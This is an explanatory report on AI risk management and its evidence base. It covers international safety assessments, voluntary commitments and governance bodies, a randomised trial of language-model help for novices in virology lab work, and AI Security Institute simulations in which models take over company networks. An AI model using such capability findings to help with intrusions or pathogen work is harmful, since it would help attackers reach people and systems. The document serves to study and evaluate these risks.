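# The evidence behind national AI risk management: scientific assessments, voluntary commitments and binding rules

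## Risk management, evidence and the timing problem for governments

General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can perform many kinds of task, such as drafting a contract, writing software or answering questions about chemistry. The best-known examples are large language models, which learn to produce text from vast amounts of it, and the agents built on them, which plan and carry out work on a computer with little supervision. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading models. Companies that train the most capable models are called frontier developers.

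More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel also found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models. Their governments therefore rely on evidence from elsewhere: international scientific assessments, tests, incident records, and developers' own accounts of their precautions. Researchers have learned a good deal from this evidence about what can go wrong, but much less about which precautions work.

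### The four components of risk management

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides risk management into four components: identification, analysis and evaluation, mitigation, and governance. An organisation repeats this cycle, using what it has learnt each time. For example, it could apply all four components to the risk that a general-purpose model helps someone break into a computer network.

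Risk identification usually starts with threat modelling, a structured description of how a harm would occur. In a cyberattack, for example, the attacker has to learn about the target, find a flaw in its software, write code that exploits the flaw, hide that code from antivirus programs, and then steal or destroy something. For each step, the analyst asks who could already do it and who could do it only with a model's help. The analyst's list will have gaps, so developers also consult outside experts and pay people who report flaws in their systems.

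Risk analysis estimates the size of a risk, and risk evaluation compares it with what the organisation will accept. Much of the evidence for the estimate comes from tests. In the final of a competition for AI security tools run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one system found 77% of the flaws planted by the organisers in real software, and some that nobody had planted. That is strong evidence about one step of an attack, but an attacker would still have more to do to use a flaw against a defended network. Test scores can also be too high if the questions have leaked into the training data, or too low if a model stalls on a trivial error that a criminal using it would fix. Developers therefore add red-teaming, in which people play the attacker and adapt their methods to the system. The comparison with an acceptable level of risk is weaker still, because frontier developers mostly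 lack the explicit numerical limits used in aviation and nuclear power. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model.

Mitigation means making the harm less likely or less severe. A developer can train the model to refuse, run a second program that spots requests for malicious code, close the accounts of known attackers and reserve the riskiest functions for customers whose identity it has checked. Each of these measures sometimes fails, which is why developers use several. None of them reaches an attacker who uses an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, because that attacker works offline and has no account to close. Heavy restrictions also hinder defenders, because engineers who want to repair flaws use the same capability to find them as attackers do.

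Governance determines who may delay a release, who records the test results, who must be told about an incident and what protects an employee who reports a problem. It also keeps the risk management cycle going by making someone responsible for noticing when a threat model is out of date. In November 2025 a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Although the figure is the developer's own, any threat model that had assumed a skilled human at every step needed rewriting after the report.

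### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

Safeguards cost money and annoy customers, so developers tend to reserve the stricter ones for models that seem to need them. A capability threshold is a defined level of dangerous ability at which extra safeguards should apply. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated precaution if a model reaches that level.

Suppose an imaginary developer, Norfell, publishes this promise. If one of its models breaks into at least three of ten well-defended practice networks without human help, Norfell will offer that model only to security teams it has vetted, and will protect the model's files against professional thieves before anyone outside the company can use it. Norfell tests its next model for a day with basic tools, and the model breaks into two networks. The company then releases it to everyone without breaking its promise. A month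 later, an outside team gives the same model better tools and a week, and it breaks into five.

A developer can miss a dangerous capability without acting in bad faith. Its safety commitment is only as reliable as the testing behind it, and the people who decide how much effort to put into testing also want to release the model. Similarly, outside testers have reportedly drawn more hacking ability out of some models, by equipping them with extra software, than the tests before release had found. A careful developer can add safeguards even when it is unsure whether a model is dangerous. Several did so against biological misuse in 2025 because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

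### The evidence dilemma

Governments face Norfell's problem on a larger scale. If they act early, they may lock in rules that are ineffective or harmful. If they wait for firm evidence, people may suffer harms that a rule would have prevented. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. The United Nations panel emphasizes the risk of waiting, because the moment for a decision may have passed by the time the evidence exists.

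Every new technology poses some version of this timing problem, but several features make it sharper for AI, most obviously speed. The panel notes that electricity took decades to reach most households and the web took about 15 years to reach a billion users, while ChatGPT had 100 million users in two months. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, since a hundred million is a lower bar than a billion and ChatGPT launched on an internet that already existed. The growth in ability is harder to discount. One study the panel cites found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Major legislation typically takes years. If a law took three years to pass and the trend held, those tasks would be about 35 times longer by the end at the slower rate and about 500 times longer at the faster one. Trends of this kind can break,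 but legislators cannot plan on that happening.

Testing is a second difficulty. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that, at the opening of the UN's July 2026 meeting in Geneva, Secretary-General António Guterres complained that societies test medicines and toys before children get them but had let AI reach children first. The complaint has force, but drug trials are an awkward model for AI. A trial examines a fixed substance for a stated use, whereas people use general-purpose models for purposes their makers never listed, and no set of tests before release can cover them all. Results from such tests also do not reliably predict how a system behaves in use, a problem researchers call the evaluation gap. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models adjusted to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely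 to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests barely changed.

Developers know what data they trained a model on, what problems came up during training and how the model did on internal tests, but they publish only part of this information. Some of their reasons for withholding the rest are legitimate, such as security and trade secrets, but a ministry lacks that information whatever the reason.

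Acting early is also risky because rules can become outdated. Some rules select models for scrutiny by the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers have since learnt to improve a model's answers by using more computing power when the model runs, which a training threshold does not count. But waiting can have irreversible consequences, since nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

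Governments can require evidence as well as wait for it, which the dilemma arguably overlooks. A duty to report incidents or disclose test results imposes a comparatively small burden if the risk turns out to be small, and it produces the information needed for a stricter rule later. China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to take such measures. This seems the best available way to soften the dilemma, but it does not remove it, because incident reports come after incidents and governments must still decide what to do in the meantime.

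### Two questions and seven kinds of evidence

Arguments about AI policy often merge the question of whether a risk exists with the question of whether a given measure reduces it. For cyberattacks, there is more evidence on the first question than on the second. Reports from developers and security firms document that criminals and state-linked groups use general-purpose AI in their operations, which answers much of the first question. The size of the risk remains uncertain, because a rise in recorded attacks may come from AI, an unrelated cause or better detection. Now suppose a developer closes 500 accounts whose owners had asked for malicious code. The number of closures doesn't show whether any attacks were prevented. Finding out would require knowing what the owners did next, including how many opened a new account or downloaded an open-weight model.

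Evidence that a safeguard works can also be stronger than evidence about the risk it addresses. For example, a developer can show that a filter blocks most requests for help with a dangerous pathogen, while experts still disagree about how much that help would benefit a novice without a laboratory, materials or practice.

There is little evidence on whether AI risk management works. Bengio and colleagues judge the evidence of its real-world effectiveness to be limited, and the United Nations panel found that the dozens of governance instruments already in use rarely include any measurement of their effects. This does not show that the measures are ineffective. Most are very new, and a seat-belt law would also have had little evidence behind it in its first year. A government still has to justify a particular rule after it has proved that a danger exists, but a company can't treat the missing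 proof for that rule as evidence that the danger is small.

Seven kinds of evidence bear on the two questions. In the table, "uplift" means how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis, in which experts weigh existing research | Where researchers agree, disagree or have no data | Anything that the underlying studies missed |
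| Controlled test of a model, or of people with and without it | What a model can do under set conditions, and in the best designs its uplift | What people will do with it outside the test |
| Incident record | That a harm has happened, and sometimes how | How common the harm is, or whether AI made the difference |
| Document study, in which researchers score what developers publish | What a developer has promised or disclosed | Whether its staff do what the document describes |
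| Case history of a single decision | How a promise fared under commercial or political pressure | What usually happens |
| Legal and enforcement record | What the law demands and how authorities have responded to breaches | Whether fewer people came to harm |
| Comparison with other industries | What similar rules achieved where they had decades to work | That AI resembles those industries in the ways that matter |

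### Promises, codes, laws and the summits

Norfell's promise could have any of three legal positions with the same wording. On the company's website, it is a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no authority can enforce as such and that Norfell can rewrite next month. In a statute, it is a binding rule, and an authority or court can punish a breach. A code of practice falls between the two. Developers may sign it to show how they meet a legal duty, but those who decline still have that duty. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) explains that the European Union's code for general-purpose AI works this way, helping companies comply with the EU's AI Act. This scale ranks only enforceability. A voluntary commitment can be as severe as a promise to halt development, and a binding rule may require little more than that a company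 publish a document.

Governments' joint declarations at AI summits are voluntary. At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in November 2023, leaders gave the mandate for the *International AI Safety Report*. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers signed voluntary commitments to publish frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. France, with India's help, renamed the February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit and shifted its agenda towards access, jobs and sustainability. Bruun and colleagues count 62 states, the African Union and the EU among the signatories of the Paris declaration. China signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom, host of the first summit, did not.

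The United States rejoined the endorsing countries at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Mint's *India AI Impact Summit declaration endorsed by 88 nations, global organisations* (2026) lists it and China among the 88 endorsers, which Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) breaks down into 86 countries and two international organisations. This text was perhaps easier to support widely. On security, participants recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and appropriate policy frameworks, and the charter and two sharing platforms they noted are all voluntary.

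On a separate track, the United Nations General Assembly created the scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars, puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. It found little common ground in the delegations' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI policy to rest on human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China contained no reference to human rights. Access to the technology was the recurring theme. The United States had rejected the whole initiative the year before. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 member states "almost impossible" that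 week. According to Donmez, she advised governments to introduce safeguards without waiting for such agreement. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027.

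## How the international assessments are written, reviewed and endorsed

In a scientific assessment, appointed experts synthesise existing research for policymakers without recommending policy. Two such assessments, the *International AI Safety Report* and the reports of the United Nations' scientific panel, now cover advanced AI for governments everywhere. Their value depends on which studies the writers chose and how fairly they weighed them, so a government that relies on either needs to know who picked the writers, who read the drafts and who could change the wording.

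### A report under one chair

The safety report began as an agreement among the governments at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement from the summit's last day, records that the countries represented, including China and the United States, would support an independent report on the most advanced models. As host, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it and promised to set up a secretariat. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. His brief was to summarise the best existing research and identify gaps, without recommending policy or regulation.

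Three months later the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the procedures. The chair has the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the content, including the wording. The secretariat recruits the writers, advises the chair on whom to choose and collates comments. The writers have to state where experts agree, explain where and why experts disagree, and acknowledge the limits of the evidence. They may cite high-quality work that no journal has reviewed, because the field moves too fast for them to wait for journal review.

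These procedures formally covered only the first report and required a review before the next. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice last updated in July 2025, still presents them as the rules of the series, and Bengio and colleagues describe much the same chain of authority for the 2026 edition. More than 30 writers produced that edition, under two lead writers and three chapter leads. Outside specialists read early drafts on their own subjects. A consolidated draft then went to 24 senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers incorporated comments where they thought it appropriate. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and at Mila, the Montréal institute that Bengio founded, ran the process.

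Under the 2024 procedures, a nominee on the advisory panel who thinks a paragraph exaggerates the danger of open-weight models can object in writing or at one of the panel's meetings (there must be at least two). The chair and the secretariat then look for wording that the whole panel can accept. If they fail, Bengio decides. The nominee sees a near-final version and may ask for the objection to appear in a footnote or an appendix, but cannot remove the paragraph.

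### Editions and scope

The main editions have been timed for international summits. The interim version of the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* came out in May 2024 for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025 for the Paris summit. By that autumn, the writers thought enough had changed to justify two short updates, the first in October 2025. The second edition came out in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit, and covers evidence up to December 2025. By the autumn of 2026, it therefore described the field as it had stood about ten months earlier.

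No treaty or UN resolution requires anyone to produce a third edition. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they settled on a long-term international home, and Bengio would remain chair for 2025. The UK government added in a press release that talks at the UN and among the national AI safety institutes would inform the choice of home. Bengio also chaired the 2026 edition, when half of the secretariat was still British.

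The 2026 edition covers only what Bengio and colleagues call emerging risks, meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, all of which the 2025 edition addressed. They argue that rigorous analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that the UN panel would cover the broader concerns. This division of labour is reasonable, but it left a gap, because the UN panel had not yet met when the 2026 edition appeared and its first report was five months away. A labour ministry worried about biased hiring software, for example, has to go back to the 2025 edition. The boundary is also hard to explain, since the 2026 edition still covers the effects of AI on jobs and personal autonomy but not on privacy.

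### What "backed by 30 countries" means

None of the governments involved was asked to agree with the safety report's findings, although press coverage has described the report as backed by 30 countries. The press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, attributes the backing to an Expert Advisory Panel of representatives nominated by "over 30 countries and international organisations". The 2026 edition lists 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). According to the same page, these nominees "provided technical feedback only". There is also a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. Two ministers, one British and one Indian, contributed forewords, which are the only passages that give a government's own views.

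Other publicity has not clearly distinguished the writers from the advisers. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) described a team of 96 experts "nominated by 30 countries", the UN, the EU and the OECD. Under the procedures, however, governments nominate only the members of the advisory panel, and the chair appoints the writers and the senior advisers.

The nominees come from government, academia and industry. In July 2025, the membership list for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* included France's national coordinator for AI, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Canada's chief science adviser and, for Japan, a Sony executive. Australia and the Philippines had yet to name anyone. According to the list, members also have the task of promoting the findings in their own countries, which is perhaps the most useful part of the arrangement.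 Taking part does not commit a government to anything, but an official who has read the drafts and had her comments answered can explain the report to her minister, who will then find it a little harder to dismiss as foreign opinion.

### The United Nations panel

The UN panel has a firmer legal basis. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the General Assembly established it through resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. An open call that autumn drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General chose 40 people for their expertise, taking into account discipline, region, gender and level of development, and gave "due consideration" to nominations from governments. No country may have more than two members. IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, reported that the list he announced on 4 February 2026 had two each from the United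 States, China and Germany. The General Assembly then voted to appoint all 40. Their term is three years, to February 2029, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington. Member states therefore had a say in who would write the panel's findings, but the findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Ressa told reporters at the launch briefing that they had written it in about a month and a half, with figures up to May, according to the UN's automatic transcript. That is very fast for 40 people, most of whom had never worked together. It also let the panel cover more recent developments than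 the safety report, such as Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic described in April 2026, well after the safety report's cut-off.

Working quickly probably limited how much review the report received. The panel's account of its process mentions no outside reviewers and presents the preliminary report as a basis for wider consultation with external experts later. The United Nations (2026) promised a first comprehensive report for 2027. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, that report will inform the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. Before then, the members plan shorter briefs on pressing subjects, including whether governance instruments work.

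The United Nations panel says its text reflects a "broad consensus", meaning that members affirm their broad agreement but need not endorse every point. Ressa put it more strongly at the launch, calling the findings "the minimum we all agree on" and the floor of the panel's concern, since the most contested claims had needed the most evidence and negotiation. These two descriptions do not quite match. If members may disagree with individual points, some sentences are not part of a minimum that all 40 accept, and a reader cannot tell which. The 2024 procedures for the safety report at least allow a named objection in a footnote.

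Resolution 79/325 also limits the panel to the non-military domain, which excludes autonomous weapons and any risks from chemical and biological misuse that concern the military. This boundary is awkward to draw because the same model can find software flaws for a bank, a criminal or an army. The safety report has chapters on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical risks but none on military uses, so defence ministries have to look elsewhere for an assessment of those.

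### Government approval at the IPCC

People often compare both bodies to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research since 1988. The UK government named the IPCC as an inspiration for the safety report's guiding principles. The two AI bodies adopted the IPCC's neutrality on policy and its method of synthesising existing work, but not government approval, its best-known feature.

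At the IPCC, scientists write a long report, and experts and governments comment on the drafts. Delegates from member governments then meet the lead authors and go through the summary for policymakers line by line until they agree on every sentence. Oweke emphasises in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the experts keep responsibility for assessing the evidence and for the integrity of the conclusions. Governments also help define the questions at the start.

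| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | The chair, advised by the secretariat | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | An elected bureau of scientists, largely from government nominations |
| Who has the last word on the text | The chair | The 40 members | Governments, with the authors, for the summary |
| What states accept | Nothing in the text | Nothing in the text | Every line of the summary |
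| Time between full reports | About a year | A year | Six to seven years |

Approval makes a finding politically harder to deny. A government whose delegation accepted a sentence about rising seas cannot easily call it an activist's opinion at the next climate conference, and its negotiators start from the same facts as everyone else's. This is very useful if the aim is joint action. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) likewise concluded from the experience of climate change that a shared, science-based understanding is an important first step towards joint action.

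This approval process takes time and puts pressure on the wording. Oweke reports that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. A six-year cycle that began when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would end in late 2028, with authors still negotiating sentences about models no longer in use. A delegation that dislikes a finding can also hold out for a weaker version of it. The temptation to do so would be obvious with AI, because a handful of countries are home to the companies whose products the scientists are assessing.

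The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* offered a compromise in which an advisory council would have revised the report's language and approved the final version. The council would have aimed for consensus but settled for a two-thirds majority, with dissent in footnotes. No single government could have blocked a sentence, although a large enough coalition could have. According to Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, the developing countries wanted governments to have at least a loose link for guiding the panel, while the countries of the Global North fervently opposed any channel for government influence. The final resolution did not set even the panel's rules of procedure. The panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write them, whereas at the IPCC a plenary of all member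 states decides the rules.

Annual reports without government approval seem the better choice for a field that changes this quickly, because endorsement of a six-year-old description of AI would be of little use. But this means governments have to be persuaded after publication, and a government that dislikes a report can ignore it.

### The position of the United States

Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 safety report but declined to sign the final version. The United States had been among the countries at Bletchley, and in July 2025 a lawyer at the Department of Commerce was still its nominee on the advisory panel. The panel list in the 2026 edition has no American entry.

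Nobody has given a public reason, and the Department of Commerce did not answer when a journalist asked. Officials may have objected to something in the text. The decision may also have been part of a general retreat from international bodies, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. The timing fits that second explanation, but the United States endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration in the same month as the decision, which does not fit. Neither explanation can be ruled out.

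The refusal did not change the findings, which needed no government's consent, but it matters politically. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world, according to the UN panel. The government with the most direct authority over frontier developers is therefore the one that has withheld even the weak backing on offer.

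The American position at the UN has been more mixed. The United States let the panel be created when resolution 79/325 was adopted by consensus, without any state calling for a vote, but it rejected the wider initiative that same year. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the panel, but all members serve in a personal capacity. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the United States took part in the July 2026 Dialogue at working level. The US speaker, an adviser from the White House science office, stressed adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. The EU's representative spoke of the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline.

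### Who chooses the writers, and what companies can influence

Bengio is one of the most prominent scientists to have warned that AI could threaten human survival. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, has dismissed such fears as nonsense. It is reasonable to question whether Bengio should both appoint the writers and settle the wording, but the best reply is that he appointed people who disagree with each other. Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, are known for arguing that AI is a normal technology whose effects will unfold slowly. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who are much more worried, are also senior advisers. Including people with such different views does not remove the chair's influence, but it makes it more likely that someone will notice if the text is one-sided.

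The writers' geographic range is a weaker point. Nearly all who list an institution work in Europe or North America, though Kwan Yee Ng works for Beijing-based Concordia AI. Nominees from Kenya, Rwanda, Indonesia and elsewhere sit on the advisory panel, but they comment on drafts and don't decide what goes into them. The UN panel is more geographically diverse, with 40 authors from 37 countries, including Russia, Iran and Pakistan, none of which was at Bletchley.

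The UK government says on its page about the 2025 edition that industry leaders took part in the review and that the writers included feedback where needed. Its claim on the same page that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" therefore cannot be literally true. Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reviewed the 2026 edition, which covers the dangers of their own products and the adequacy of their own safeguards.

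It still makes sense to ask developers to review the report, because they know things about their models that outsiders would otherwise get wrong, and none of the writers lists a frontier developer as an employer. Reviewers can only suggest changes. Readers can't see which suggestions the writers accepted, because the report names the reviewers but doesn't print their comments. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments together with the authors' replies. Doing the same for AI would take little effort and would confirm or dispel most suspicions.

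The civil society review is also not entirely external. About 30 organisations took part, and at least five of them, including SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alan Turing Institute, employ people who were writers of the same edition. Some of the outside readers were therefore colleagues of the writers, which is hard to avoid in a small field.

At the UN, governments broadly agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies. Oweke counts four of its 40 members whose main jobs are at such companies in the United States, yet the UN's own press release describes the members as independent of any company. The two statements are formally compatible, because members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. But a researcher may still soften a sentence about their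 employer without being told to. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed keeping industry mainly in a separate advisory council and allowing no more than three experts with industry ties in each working group. Instead, company researchers are among the UN panel's authors and help decide the final text. The safety report is stricter on this point, since companies only review it.

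Funding and staffing can also give outsiders influence over the assessments. The UK pays for much of the safety report's secretariat and owns the report's copyright. The UN panel says it could not have worked without contributions from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic body. Oweke writes that member states did not want to entrust the panel's secretariat to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on several agencies. The office still coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies. To protect the panel's independence, the people who help with drafting answer to its members on substance and to the United Nations University only on administrative matters.

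### Why their agreement counts for less than two findings

When two groups of experts reach the same conclusion separately, each is a check on the other. Suppose each group has a one-in-five chance of being wrong about some point. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only one time in 25, but if the second group took the point from the first, both will be wrong one time in five, so their agreement adds no evidence.

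The two AI assessments fall between these cases. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are senior advisers to the 2026 safety report and members of the UN panel. Balaraman Ravindran, another UN panel member, was India's nominee on the safety report's advisory panel in July 2025. The UN's nominee at that time was Amandeep Gill, who now coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. The other 36 members of the UN panel were free to disagree with the safety report, and they appear neither in its 2026 credits nor on that list of nominees.

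The UN panel's bibliography lists the 2026 safety report twice, under different numbers, and the panel relies on it for several of its most important statements about governance. These include the statements that assurance of safety depends largely on the goodwill of developers, and that existing governance instruments are fragmented, concentrated at the corporate level and insufficient. The panel also cites the safety report when it describes the evidence dilemma. So when a minister hears that two international bodies have found current governance insufficient, both findings mostly reflect the judgement of Bengio and colleagues in the safety report.

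Not every shared conclusion has this problem. The UN panel claims that governance instruments rarely include any measurement of their real-world effects, citing a database of risk mitigations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and an index that compares how countries govern AI. The index's lead author, Yi Zeng, was China's nominee on the safety report's advisory panel, but the data were collected separately. The UN panel therefore gives governments a second reason to believe the safety report's finding that evidence on whether risk management works is limited.

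## Controlled tests and trials of AI systems

The international assessments rely largely on controlled tests to describe what AI models can do. In these tests, someone sets a task, fixes the conditions and measures the result. Developers run the same kinds of test to decide whether a new model needs stricter safeguards. A test can establish that a model did a certain thing on a certain day. Using that result to make a decision about the public requires several further judgements, and people who argue about a test result often disagree about one of these.

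### From a test to a decision

Suppose a developer fears that unskilled criminals will use its next AI model to take over company networks. A step-by-step account of how this could happen is called a threat model. The developer can't test this by having criminals attack real companies, so it chooses a proxy task, a safe and measurable exercise that resembles the dangerous activity. Staff compare the model's score on the exercise with a capability threshold, and if they judge that the model has reached it, the company adds the safeguards it has promised.

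Choosing the proxy involves guessing that the exercise contains whatever makes the real activity hard. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Such puzzles test single skills, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests whether a model can combine these skills to attack a whole simulated network, which is much harder. In spring 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level puzzles but took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer might have withheld the model if its threshold was based on the puzzles, but released it if the threshold required reliable takeovers.

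The score also depends on the test conditions. AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and The Decoder reports that performance was still rising at that limit. An attacker with more money might therefore do better than 3 in 10. A success is more informative than a failure, because a model that fails may only have lacked time or suitable tools, like Norfell's. AISI therefore treats its results as a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

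Developers mostly describe their thresholds in words, so someone has to judge whether a model's test scores fit the description. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, examines one such judgment in OpenAI's documentation for two models from late 2026. In biology, scores had fallen slightly on tests for the company's High threshold and risen slightly on tests for the more severe Critical threshold. OpenAI concluded that both models met only the High threshold. The blogger doubted that they deserved the Critical label but was not confident that they didn't.

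Even a well-chosen threshold does not guarantee that the safeguard will work. Testers often measure dangerous abilities with the safeguards off, because they want to know what a model could do for someone who got round them. A high score is therefore a reason to have a safeguard, but testers need a separate test to find out whether a particular filter stops attackers. Anthropic says its evaluations help it design appropriate safeguards. This is plausible, since a developer that knows which steps of an attack a model performs well also knows which requests to watch.

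### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Test scores are an especially doubtful proxy for practical ability in biology, because most tests consist of written questions and laboratory work is done by hand. Language models already outperform experts on some of these written tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether the models help beginners with laboratory work, which the researchers describe as the largest and longest of its kind.

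Researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received objectives but no instructions or human help. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen out dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them, so their expectations could not influence the results.

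The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). These percentages look more precise than they are, since one more success in the model group would have made them almost equal, and two more would have put that group ahead.

Hong and colleagues estimated the ratio of the two success rates at 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Multiplying the internet group's rate by the ends of that interval gives a range from about one completion among 77 people to about 13. The trial therefore does not rule out either that the models greatly reduce novices' chances of success or that they more than double them.

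The trial does rule out a completion rate that experts had thought likely. When they planned it, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, or about 14 people and 31. Far fewer than 31 people finished. But the ratio between the two assumed rates, about 2.1, is well inside the interval. So the trial is good evidence that this work is very hard for novices, with or without a model, but poor evidence of how much a model multiplies their chances. With so few completions, it had about a two-in-three chance of missing a true doubling of the odds.

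The model group did somewhat better on measures short of full completion. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but that comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who dropped out after random assignment. For 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the model group.

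After low completion rates weakened the planned comparisons, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 28 would succeed with a language model under the central estimate, with an interval from about 15 to about 52. The estimated probability of any benefit is about 86%. A modest uplift therefore seems the best reading. However, governments worry about the rare person with unusual talent or persistence, and an average over ordinary participants reveals little about such people.

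These results may not apply to the models of 2026. The participants mostly used models available in June 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and ChatGPT-5 became available only on day 28 of 39. Some of the obstacles they faced could change quickly. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents in one of the central tasks, and specialised systems released since make fewer errors of that kind. In the model group, 40% never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and users may become more skilled. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do.

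Other obstacles may last longer. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. The organisers also spared participants several difficulties by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some tasks and not asking anyone to combine the tasks into a single project. A better model would remove only some of these obstacles, and a written test can't show how many.

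### Simulated attacks on company networks

Cyber tests need no students or cell cultures, so researchers can repeat them soon after each new model appears. AISI's best-known simulation, The Last Ones, divides an attack on a company network into 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that human experts would need 20 hours to complete them all. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that in May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview also took over a second simulation, of an industrial control system. AISI then built harder networks, and on 1 December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which covers the hardest one so far. Mathur gives the number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

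| Results published | Model | Simulation | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None (average of 16 steps out of 32) |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (average of 22 steps) |
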